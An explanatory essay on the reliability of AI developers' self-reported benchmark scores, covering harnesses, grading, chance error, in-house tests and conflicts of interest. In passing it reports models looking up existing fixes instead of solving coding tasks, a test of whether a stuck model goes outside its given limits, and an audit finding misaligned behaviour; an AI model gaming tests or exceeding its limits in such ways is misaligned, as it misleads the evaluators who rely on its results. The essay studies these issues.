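# How reliable are AI developers' own benchmark results?

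## How a benchmark score gets into a model announcement

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks might be exam questions, faults in real software or customers' complaints. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of tasks a model solved, and the model with the best result on a well-known benchmark is called the "state of the art". When a company releases a new model, it publishes an announcement, or launch post, which usually includes a table comparing the model's scores with those of the company's older models and its competitors. Scores that a company publishes for its own model are called self-reported. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan judged that outright fraud in these tables is rare. Most of the argument is about the choices companies make in producing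 scores that are accurately reported.

### From the research paper to the launch post

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove in a surface from which surveyors measured heights, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces AI benchmarks back to a 1987 speech-recognition test from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It gives a larger role to ImageNet, an image-classification test on which a neural network beat its competitors so clearly in 2012 that it set off the deep-learning boom. ImageNet's organisers withheld the answers to the test images and scored the entries themselves, and the winners described their methods in peer-reviewed papers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues,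 2022) criticised researchers for treating results on ImageNet and the language test GLUE as progress towards general ability, which is much broader than what either test measured.

With commercial language models, the announcement moved to company websites. OpenAI published scores for GPT-4 in a launch post in March 2023, and when Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus a year later, it took its figures for GPT-4 from that post. Companies often add a longer document with further results, called a "model card" or "system card". Neither the launch post nor the longer document needs an outside reviewer's approval.

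Buyers use benchmark scores because they have little else to judge models by. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) likens a model to a credence good, a product whose quality the customer cannot directly assess, and says that investors, the press and regulators also act on scores. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), coding scores increasingly inform decisions about which models to deploy. One buyer, the coding-tool maker Cursor, wrote its own test after noticing that public scores no longer matched what developers thought of the models, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*.

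Less than an hour after Anthropic's announcement, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, told VentureBeat's readers of new highs on "a variety of third-party benchmarks". "Third-party" here describes who built the tests, not who ran them. Researchers use launch tables too. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected tests for audit if at least two of five recent release reports had cited them. Eriksson and colleagues note that benchmarks also have a legal role in the European Union, where the AI Act uses them to help decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk".

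### One score, step by step

Suppose a company wants to publish a score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from popular Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the code and the report, then edits the code. It passes if the failing tests now succeed and no other tests break.

The company first picks a version of the model to test. The choice is not always obvious, because developers update models after release, so one name can cover several systems. The same underlying model can also have two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

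The harness comes next. It is the software around the model during the test, including the prompts, tools, retries, time limits and the code that extracts the answer. Engineers often call the part that supplies the tools and prompts the "scaffold". Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Scores also depend on the machines that run the test. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work on a computer's command line, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified.

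Most current models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which limits how much computation the model can use before it answers. High settings are slow and expensive. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, recorded about 44 minutes and $26.54 per task at the "max" setting. The highest setting also doesn't always give the best score. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, it corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on one test, Vending-Bench, from "max" to "high".

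A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the company must decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. The most common figure, pass@1, is the share of tasks the model solves on the first attempt. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds. A stricter measure, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls pass^k, requires all *k* to succeed. If a model solves a task 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of passing with three attempts is about 98% (1 − 0.25³) under pass@k and about 42% (0.75³) under pass^k.

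A grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, then decides whether each answer is correct. SWE-bench Verified uses a suite of software tests, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, uses a second language model. Graders make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". After Anthropic fixed that and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Because the company made both changes together, the two scores don't show how much of the increase was due to the grader.

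Even with all of this fixed, scores still vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses. A pass@1 score from a single run shifted by between 2.2 and 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, which is at least as large as many of the improvements that launch posts advertise. Chance error is also larger on benchmarks with few questions, such as GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 difficult science questions. Epoch AI tried various prompts and sampling settings on it with one of OpenAI's open models and got averages from 74% to 80%, differences too small to be statistically significant. For a single run at that level on 198 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a measured score) is about 3 points, so this result is roughly what one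 should expect.

Finally, the developer decides which scores to publish and which competitors' scores to show beside them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when prompted to reason step by step. The competitors' scores in the same comparison came from runs without that prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it. Chan, who identified this difference, credits OpenAI with disclosing its own method in the caption. He also found that Anthropic's Claude 3 table used the original GPT-4, which was a year old, although OpenAI was by then selling GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where he could find scores for both.

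### Building, revising, selecting, running

Besides deciding how to run a test, a developer can influence the test itself. It can build an in-house benchmark, alone or with partners, or revise an existing benchmark. It can also choose which benchmarks to report, and there are many to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 different public coding benchmarks across 39 model releases from six developers in a single year.

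A developer may well have a good reason to release a new benchmark with a new model. Existing benchmarks become saturated, which means that top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. SWE-bench Verified was close to saturation by the beginning of 2026, with leading models above 80%. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for mental-health chatbots, accepts the need for a harder test as a benign reason for releasing a model and a test together. It also gives a less benign reason, that the company can optimise the model for the test during training and then use the test to present the model as superior to its competitors.

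Another reason to write new questions is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It makes a score hard to interpret because the model may be reproducing memorized answers rather than solving the problems. The standard protection is a held-out test, whose questions developers cannot see. A company that writes its own benchmark can hide the questions from its rivals, but internally it can at most keep them from the people who train the model.

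CORE-Bench is a clear case for revising a benchmark, and there are odder examples. On a simulated airline desk, Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. Anthropic advises developers to read the records of test runs and revise any benchmark that penalises valid solutions, which seems right.

A company cannot report every benchmark result, so it has to choose which ones to include. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the reports for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, probably because the benchmark is saturated. But it cautions that developers may also omit a benchmark because of cost or strategy, and outsiders cannot tell the reason from the missing score.

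An invented example shows how much each kind of control can change a score. A company called Tern has a new model that solves 300 of the 500 tasks (60%) on a public coding benchmark, using the standard harness and one attempt per task.

Tern could run the test differently. With Tern's own harness and a higher reasoning effort, the model would solve 330 tasks, and Tern would report 66% in its launch post.

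Tern could instead keep the standard set-up and revise the test. Its engineers read the 200 failures, find 40 tasks whose graders reject correct answers, and remove those tasks. The model has now solved 300 of 460 tasks, or 65.2%. All 40 faults are real, but the engineers had no reason to read the 300 successes. Suppose lax graders had accepted wrong answers in 20 of them. Removing those tasks too would have lowered the score to 280 of 440, or 63.6%.

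Tern could instead *select* a different benchmark. The same model scores 74% on another public coding test, so Tern puts that score in the table.

Finally, Tern could *build* its own benchmark. It writes 200 tasks modelled on what its customers ask for, which is also the work it has spent a year training the model to do. The model solves 156 of them, or 78%.

So the launch post could report 60, 65, 66, 74 or 78% without anyone at Tern falsifying anything. Anyone with access to the model can undo some of Tern's choices by going back to the standard harness, restoring the 40 discarded tasks, or running the benchmark that Tern left out. But outsiders can't rerun the 200 customer tasks unless Tern publishes them.

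### Who runs the test

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, classifies evaluations by how independent the tester is from the developer. In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party evaluation, it contracts someone else to test the model, and in a third-party evaluation, an independent tester does so. People often use "third-party" more loosely, for any test run by someone other than the developer, even under contract.

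The terms of an outside evaluation can be hard to classify. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic gave it access through its programming interface and supplied some information. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. The agreement involved no payment, so "contracted" is not quite the right word, even though METR relied on Anthropic for access and Anthropic had a say in the wording. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations of the leading companies typically depend on the company opting in, or commissioning the work and paying for it.

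An independent rerun, in which a third party repeats a test the developer has already published a score for, needs less cooperation from the developer. Any paying customer can run benchmark questions on a publicly sold model. If the model is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters can be downloaded, anyone with enough hardware can test it without asking the developer. The developer of a closed model still sets some of the testing conditions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outsiders who tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had some of their prompts refused or passed to a weaker model. It also reports that some evaluators withheld their private questions because Anthropic required every user to let it retain prompts for 30 days.

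## Four views on how far developers' own scores can be trusted

People who write about AI benchmarks disagree about how much a developer's permitted choices change its scores, and in which direction. Four overlapping views cover most of what they have written, and Chan's article alone contains arguments for three.

### Mostly accurate, and companies need tests of their own

Chan answers the question in his title with the subtitle "Of course not", but he writes that "specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct". He advises readers to skip the headline and look up which test, method and rival model the company used. He would believe a large gap between two models and ignore one of less than a point. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs, which directly supports him on at least one test.

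It is also plausible that developers report accurate scores, because outsiders can repeat a public test, rivals have good reason to do so, and a company caught exaggerating loses credibility with the people it wanted to impress. If exaggerating brings a gain *g*, and the company expects to be caught with probability *p* and suffer a loss *c*, then exaggerating is worthwhile only when *g* > *pc*. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who writes about evaluation, recounts how Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 model, got much lower numbers than OpenAI had reported, and posted the details on X. So *p* isn't negligible for a famous test. The size of *c* is less clear, since a customer who learns that one score was exaggerated may still prefer the model.

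The case for in-house tests starts with the faults of public ones. OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark partly because models had seen the answers. When its researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of one task, the model reproduced details of the problem and of the human-written fix, down to the line numbers. OpenAI concluded that privately written tests are expensive but "increasingly necessary", and recommended another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the meantime. It later audited SWE-bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a public correction that shows at least some good faith.

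Companies that make coding tools give realism as another reason for in-house testing. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what a code change would need before they would accept it. One task in Cursor's in-house test consists of an error trace and the word "fix", because that is how engineers write to a model. Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major model, but Cursor also has its own model, and the description appears on a page advertising Claude Fable 5's record score on Cursor's test. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) calls in-house evaluation "the new competitive differentiator", which is more a commercial reason than a scientific one.

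Finally, developers know how to get the best out of their own models. Epoch AI cites a case reported by the Chinese company MiniMax, involving tau-bench, a test with simulated customers. MiniMax's model scored 23 percentage points lower when testers used the standard programming interface that most companies support instead of MiniMax's own. So when an outsider's rerun gives a lower score than the developer published at launch, the outsider may have made the mistake.

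The reputational argument and the argument for private tests are hard to reconcile, though. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of contamination, but it also stops outsiders from checking the score, which pushes *p* towards zero. Someone who trusts launch posts because cheats get caught has little reason to trust a score from a test that nobody else can run.

### Self-grading inflates results

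Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted in their release announcements during 2025. They concluded that these benchmarks work less as measuring tools than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. For example, LiveCodeBench was built to test coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others presented it as a reasoning test, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also kept citing a benchmark after it had been criticised. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test. More than 60% of the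 year's mentions of that test came after this estimate.

This is good evidence that companies use scores to persuade, but not yet that the scores are too high, because putting the wrong label on a coding score doesn't change the number. The simplest way to inflate a score is to pick the best of several tries. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools*, a study of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, found that large companies privately tested many variants of a model and released only the best one's score. If a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a chance error of about 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 4.6 points above the true level, even though every score is genuine.

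Developers can report inflated scores without intending to. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) retested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with many differently worded instructions. Most of the models' published scores were above the median score from the retests. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" and compares it to p-hacking, where scientists try several analyses and report the one that worked, but it acknowledges that a developer may simply have reported the prompt that did best during development. Someone who thinks developers know their models best would argue that if one instruction suits a model, users should use it too, and the median across many less suitable instructions is the wrong measure.

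*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) puts the worry about who designs the tests into a small economic model. A firm can spend effort ℓ on influencing what a benchmark gives weight to. It earns a reward *R*(*s*) that depends on its score *s*, and pays a cost *κ*(ℓ) for the effort. In the ordinary case it keeps going until the last bit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

*R*′(*s*) · ∂*s*/∂ℓ = *κ*′(ℓ)

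*R*′ is the value of an extra point, and ∂*s*/∂ℓ is how easily effort moves the score. When either goes up, the firm spends more on influence. The paper predicts too few independent benchmarks and too many that "flatter their producers". These conclusions follow from the paper's assumptions, so they are a reason to look for such influence in real benchmarks, but they don't show how much there is.

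Critics who hold this view often draw comparisons with other industries. Nick McGreivy, an AI researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, compared letting developers of scientific AI tools judge how useful those tools are to letting drug companies decide whether their drugs go on sale. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) makes the same complaint in its subtitle, "Don't Let AI be its Own Judge". It adds that people who build benchmarks may also pick examples that favour a particular kind of model, "intentionally or not".

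### True of one set-up

Reiter thought OpenAI's changes to the test in the o1 case "could perhaps be justified", but objected that they made comparison with other systems meaningless. He also called the changes gaming, so he belongs under the previous heading as well. Taken by itself, his point about comparison supports a third view, that the scores correctly describe particular set-ups but become misleading when someone compares them in a table. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly says that such tests rarely measure a model in isolation and instead measure "a model-prompt-dataset-metric arrangement".

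The fullest recent statement is Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026). Four companies announced models in one week of September 2026, and all four models had scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark: 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta's score was the highest, but no one had run the four models under the same conditions. Google and Meta said they had taken their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and OpenAI's table repeated whole blocks of figures from Anthropic's.

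Marie accepts reusing a published score if the source is clear and the method is the same. He objects to the new model getting a fresh run, a carefully tuned harness and the highest reasoning effort, while its rivals may be represented by older runs at lower effort. Here the third view begins to overlap with the second, since the set-ups differ in a way that favours whoever is publishing.

Two of Marie's examples, however, show opposite patterns. On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic reported 75.4% for its own Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 68.3% for the same model, as one would expect if companies favor their own models. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported only 26.9% for Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3%, nearly twice as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar jump, from 19.6% in Anthropic's table to 46.7% in Meta's. A different version of the test or a different harness would explain these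 gaps more easily than self-interest would. Both tables still put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

People who use benchmarks at work seem to have reached a similar position. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy. All three groups found scores useful for telling which of two models was better. The product and policy people rarely thought this was enough to act on, and one software developer had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark. Bad scores counted for more than good ones, and a research engineer called a really poor result a "hammer blow" to a project.

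This conflicts less than it seems to with the third view, that comparing models is unsafe, because interviewees were often comparing an old and a new version of their own system, where everything else can stay fixed. One engineer likened a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for comparing two people. Most of the distrust in the interviews was about how little public benchmarks resembled the work interviewees needed done, rather than about who ran the test. The exception was a venture capitalist, who said public benchmarking had "become like propaganda". The sample was small, partly recruited through referrals and confined to the United States, so it's a better guide to the kinds of doubt people have than to how common each one is.

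### The error follows the developer's interest

According to the fourth view, developers' scores err in the direction that suits the developer, so they tend to be too high on most benchmarks and too low on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. A high score on one of these evaluations may oblige the company to delay the release or add safeguards.

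Chan gives an example of each but doesn't quite draw a general claim from them. His capability example is GPT-4o's MMLU score, which used a more favourable prompt. His danger example is a test of whether GPT-4 could help people make biological weapons. OpenAI split the task into five stages, from thinking of a threat to releasing the agent. By Chan's account, GPT-4 improved experts' performance at all five stages and students' at three, and adding the stages together gives a statistically significant effect. OpenAI instead tested each stage separately and applied a statistical correction for testing several hypotheses at once. The correction divides the significance threshold by five, so a threshold of 5%, for instance, becomes 1%. Using this stricter threshold, OpenAI reported no significant effect.

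The correction is respectable and guards against false alarms. Chan objects that the five stages of one plot aren't five hypotheses, which seems right if the question is whether GPT-4 helps with the whole plot. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety practices, has made broadly similar criticisms of their reports on dangerous capabilities.

On the fourth view, developers' scores can be biased even if no one chooses a statistical method cynically, because people look harder for mistakes when they dislike a result. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it picked the tasks that its o3 model often failed, and it found many graders that rejected correct solutions. A developer has a good commercial reason to find a fault like that, since it makes the model look less capable than it is. The same fault in a test of weapons knowledge would make the model look safer than it is, so the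 developer would have no commercial reason to look for it.

On some tests, such as coding evaluations, a high score can impress programmers but also be a warning sign. OpenAI says its coding evaluations also inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The fourth view therefore gives no clear prediction for these scores.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

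The second and fourth views rest on the same argument. Written out, it goes like this:

1. A developer gains if the test gives a particular result. (Empirical.)
2. The developer makes choices that change the result, and outsiders can't see or undo all of them. (Empirical.)
3. People with a stake in a result tend to make such choices in their own favour, whether or not they mean to. (Empirical.)
4. Nothing else, such as the fear of exposure, cancels this out. (Empirical.)
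5. So developers' scores lean, on average, towards the results developers want. (Follows from 1 to 4.)
6. People who depend on a score should prefer a less slanted one if they can get it. (A value judgement.)
7. Outside testers can supply one. (Empirical.)
8. So people should rely on outside tests where they can. (Follows from 5 to 7.)

Nothing in the list requires the favoured result to be a high score. The argument leads to the second view if "particular result" always means a high score, and to the fourth if it means whatever result suits the company. The fourth view is the more consistent reading, because a company that would nudge a coding score upwards for money has the same kind of reason to nudge a danger score downwards.

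Dave and colleagues say that developers gain from high scores because scores influence which models customers adopt, and adoption drives both revenue and the attention of funders. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks "an important lever for marketing". The interviews suggest that buyers act on scores less than this implies. But the incentive exists as long as companies believe that scores sell, and their spending suggests they do. According to *Benchmarking is Broken*, they reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Developers' control over the result is hardly in dispute. The study of embedding models is direct evidence that developers tend to choose in their own favour, though much less money is at stake in that part of the field.

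The weakest premise is that nothing cancels the effect, because people inside a company can sometimes gain by publishing a lower number. Cursor found that on SWE-bench Pro, 63% of the successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8, at its "max" setting, came from looking up the existing fix instead of working it out. It then reran the test with the project's history sealed and internet access restricted. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor published both results. It has its own benchmark, so it may lose little by discrediting a public one, but that would mean the incentives are more complicated than the argument assumes.

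The last empirical premise, that outsiders would do better, needs the most evidence but is often supported by analogy instead. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash ratings for cars since 1997. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. In AI, though, outsiders have interests too. Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, identifies academics as the people with a strong motive to show good benchmark results. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, written by people who build such tests, admits that benchmark builders want the leading companies to adopt their work and don't like to point out its flaws. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluation organisations have close ties to AI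 companies through their staff and donors.

### Where the views part

If companies seldom report results from tests they built themselves, outsiders can check most of the numbers in launch posts, and the reputational argument covers nearly everything that matters. It covers much less if companies report such results often.

People who think developers' scores are mostly accurate expect outsiders who rerun public tests to get similar scores. Those who suspect inflation expect reruns to come out lower more often than higher. People who hold the third view expect differences in both directions, and expect them to shrink when the outsider copies the developer's harness and reasoning effort.

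Even a score that replicates perfectly can mislead customers if the system they get differs from the one the developer tested. It might use a different version of the model, a lower effort setting or a simpler harness.

To see whether building a test helps its owner, we can compare how the same models rank on that test and on similar ones built by others. A company's model ranking first on the company's own test isn't enough evidence, since it may simply be the best model. To see whether revising a test helps its owner, we would need to know whose scores rose when the faulty tasks were removed, and whether anyone had looked for faults that helped the owner.

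Outside checkers are not necessarily more reliable. An outsider with less skill at running the model may report too low a score on capability tests. On danger tests, the same lack of skill would make the model look safer than it is, which is the error the fourth view attributes to the developer.

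## How often developers report on tests they built or chose

About one in six of the benchmarks in major developers' 2025 launch posts were made wholly or partly by a company that used them on its own model. Baack and colleagues counted 36 of these among the 231 benchmarks in their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

The researchers picked 11 developers using two public lists, the Chatbot Arena rankings and Stanford University's record of notable models. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers read the announcements of 139 releases and noted by hand every benchmark that a company highlighted. They found none in 27 of the announcements. Thirty-five of the releases were closed models, 94 were open-weight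 and ten were fully open-source, which requires more than publishing the trained parameters.

The 16% is a share of benchmarks, not of scores, so a test that one company used once counts as much as AIME 2025, a US school mathematics competition that appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. Other developers may also use a company's in-house test. OpenAI built SimpleQA, which was the eighth most popular benchmark across all 11 developers.

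Nineteen of the 36 in-house benchmarks (52.8%) came out in 2025, which Baack and colleagues take as a sign that the practice is growing. About 65 of the 231 benchmarks dated from 2025, so developers testing their own models had built 29% of the new tests and only 10% of the older ones. That difference could reflect growth, but it could also appear if developers built tests at a steady rate. If companies promote a test while it is new and drop it once models have saturated it, most of the in-house tests in any year's launch posts will be recent. One year of data can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers list the single year as a limit on what they can say about trends.

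Companies now write a large share of the tests. Of the people who wrote the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks from 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. On the Western side, industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for 2025, while on the Chinese side it was 42.6% and 46.2%. These are shares of people, so a paper with a hundred authors counts a hundred times as much as a paper with one. "Industry" can also include firms with no model of their own to promote.

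### Picking from other people's tests

Developers choose among outside tests far more often than they build new ones. In the dataset, 146 benchmarks (63.2%) were each used by only one of the eleven developers, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Developers built only 36 tests themselves, so at least 110 of the 146 are outside tests, which is nearly half the dataset.

The popular tests don't make up for this. No benchmark appeared more often than AIME 2025, which was in 46.8% of announcements. If every announcement had that same chance of including it, a reader who picked two models at random would find scores for both only about a fifth of the time. The fifteenth most popular benchmark, another mathematics competition, was in 16% of announcements.

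Some of the variety comes from differences in what the models are built to do, rather than from cherry-picking. The dataset includes tests of image editing, speech recognition and classical Chinese poetry, which a company has no reason to run on a coding model. Launch posts can't show how often developers pick tests that make their models look good, because they leave out the other scores.

Chinese developers seem to share tests a little more than Western ones. Within the Chinese group, 64.7% of the benchmarks were used by only one developer, compared with 70.3% within the Western group. Both figures are above the overall 63.2% because a test used by one Western and one Chinese developer counts as single-developer in each group but not overall. The Chinese group had only four companies and so fewer chances for overlap, which means its lower figure probably reflects a real difference in habits.

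The contrast between closed and open-weight models is larger. Of the benchmarks highlighted for closed models, 23.7% appeared in only one closed release. For open-weight models, the share was 39.3%, even though there were nearly three times as many releases in which a benchmark could have reappeared. (It was 55.1% for fully open-source models, but with only ten releases, that doesn't mean much.) LiveCodeBench was the most popular benchmark for open-weight models but only fourteenth for closed ones, whose developers preferred GPQA-Diamond. Someone choosing between a closed and an open-weight model will therefore often find few shared tests in their launch posts.

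Baack and colleagues attribute ten of the 36 in-house benchmarks to OpenAI but don't break down the rest by developer. So their paper shows who shares tests, but not whether closed developers build their own more often than open-weight developers do.

### What the count misses

Baack and colleagues deliberately left out model cards, where companies put most of their safety results. They found no benchmark for bias, safety or resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) in any of the launch posts. In-house tests are common in these longer documents. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reported that its own "automated behavioral audit" found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall in that model than in Claude Opus 5. A count of launch posts misses this case of a company publishing an unflattering result from a test it built.

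Private tests are hard to classify even when a launch post mentions them. The researchers identified a benchmark's makers from the affiliations in its paper, but a private test may not have a paper. HiddenMath, a set of mathematics problems that Google keeps private, is in the dataset without one. Launch posts also give some private results without a score. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the model it released in September 2026, quotes an employee of the trading firm Jane Street, who calls the model state-of-the-art on the firm's "internal coding benchmarks".

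The dataset also counts variants of a test as one benchmark unless the test's logic is fundamentally different. This rule is sensible for measuring popularity, but it means the dataset can list a company's score on its own altered version of an outside test under the outside test's name.

The count also doesn't reflect how prominent each result is. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the model had matched or beaten human experts on professional tasks 70.9% of the time. The figure came from GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark. GDPval is one of 231 entries in the dataset, but its result was probably the main thing many of Fortune's readers learned about how good the model was.

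OpenAI gave more prominence to other people's tests when it launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company cited Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work; Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0; and a test of legal assignments named after Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Cognition and Harvey are outside companies, but both had tried GPT-6 Astra early, and senior staff from both praised it in OpenAI's launch post.

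### One score table from 2026

Sorting the 40 rows of scores in the GPT-6 Astra post by who made each test gives more detail than the 2025 count. The last column shows how many rows include a score for at least one model from another company.

| Kind of test | Rows | Rows with a competitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | 12 | 6 |
| OpenAI's own versions of outside tests | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 25 | 21 |

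Eight of the 12 in-house rows have "internal" in their names, such as "Internal Design Tasks". The other four come from tests OpenAI has released. One is for BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find hard-to-find facts on the web, one is for HealthBench Professional, and two are for MRCR, which tests recall from very long texts. Twelve is a minimum, because the post doesn't make clear who built some of the tests in the last group, including two in biology.

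The best example of an adapted test is OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original. Because models might have learned about old flaws in training, OpenAI built its version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. In either case, OpenAI's decision to run a second test suggests it wanted more than high scores. The other two rows for adapted tests cover versions of ExploitGym, a similar test, that check whether a model stuck on a task will go outside the limits it was given.

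So more than a third of the rows come from tests that OpenAI built or rebuilt. This share isn't directly comparable to the 16% for 2025, which counts each benchmark once across 11 companies. OpenAI also already stood out in that count for using its own tests.

The in-house and adapted tests make up all six rows on alignment, which here means whether the model stays within its instructions and reports truthfully on its work, and both rows on long texts. Only one of the six coding rows is in-house, and none of the seven under "Academic" and "Abstract reasoning" is. Readers can therefore look for other people's results on nearly all the coding tests, but on alignment they mostly have to trust OpenAI's own results, and only one of those six rows shows how any competitor did.

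When a competitor does have a score on an in-house test, OpenAI may have produced that score too. OpenAI ran Anthropic's Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a test it built, and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader. It discloses this in a footnote, and Anthropic can check the result because the test is public. Outsiders can't check the results on "Internal Database Migration Tasks", where Astra scored 63.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.8%.

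Some rows for outside tests also reflect changed or partial versions of those tests. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, Astra scored 95.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%, but according to another footnote, the Claude scores reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its system card. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access.

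In five of the table's 21 "other" rows with a competitor's score, a competitor scored higher than OpenAI. On Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. So OpenAI didn't leave out every test it lost, though it may have left out tests on which it did even worse.

### Who else has reported a score

A developer's choice of benchmark matters less if someone else has also tested the model on it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, looked at how often that happens. They pooled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, common testing software and volunteers, and merged the names that sources use for the same model or test. Each result is labeled as coming from the model's developer or from someone else, but the labels rely on the sources' own descriptions.

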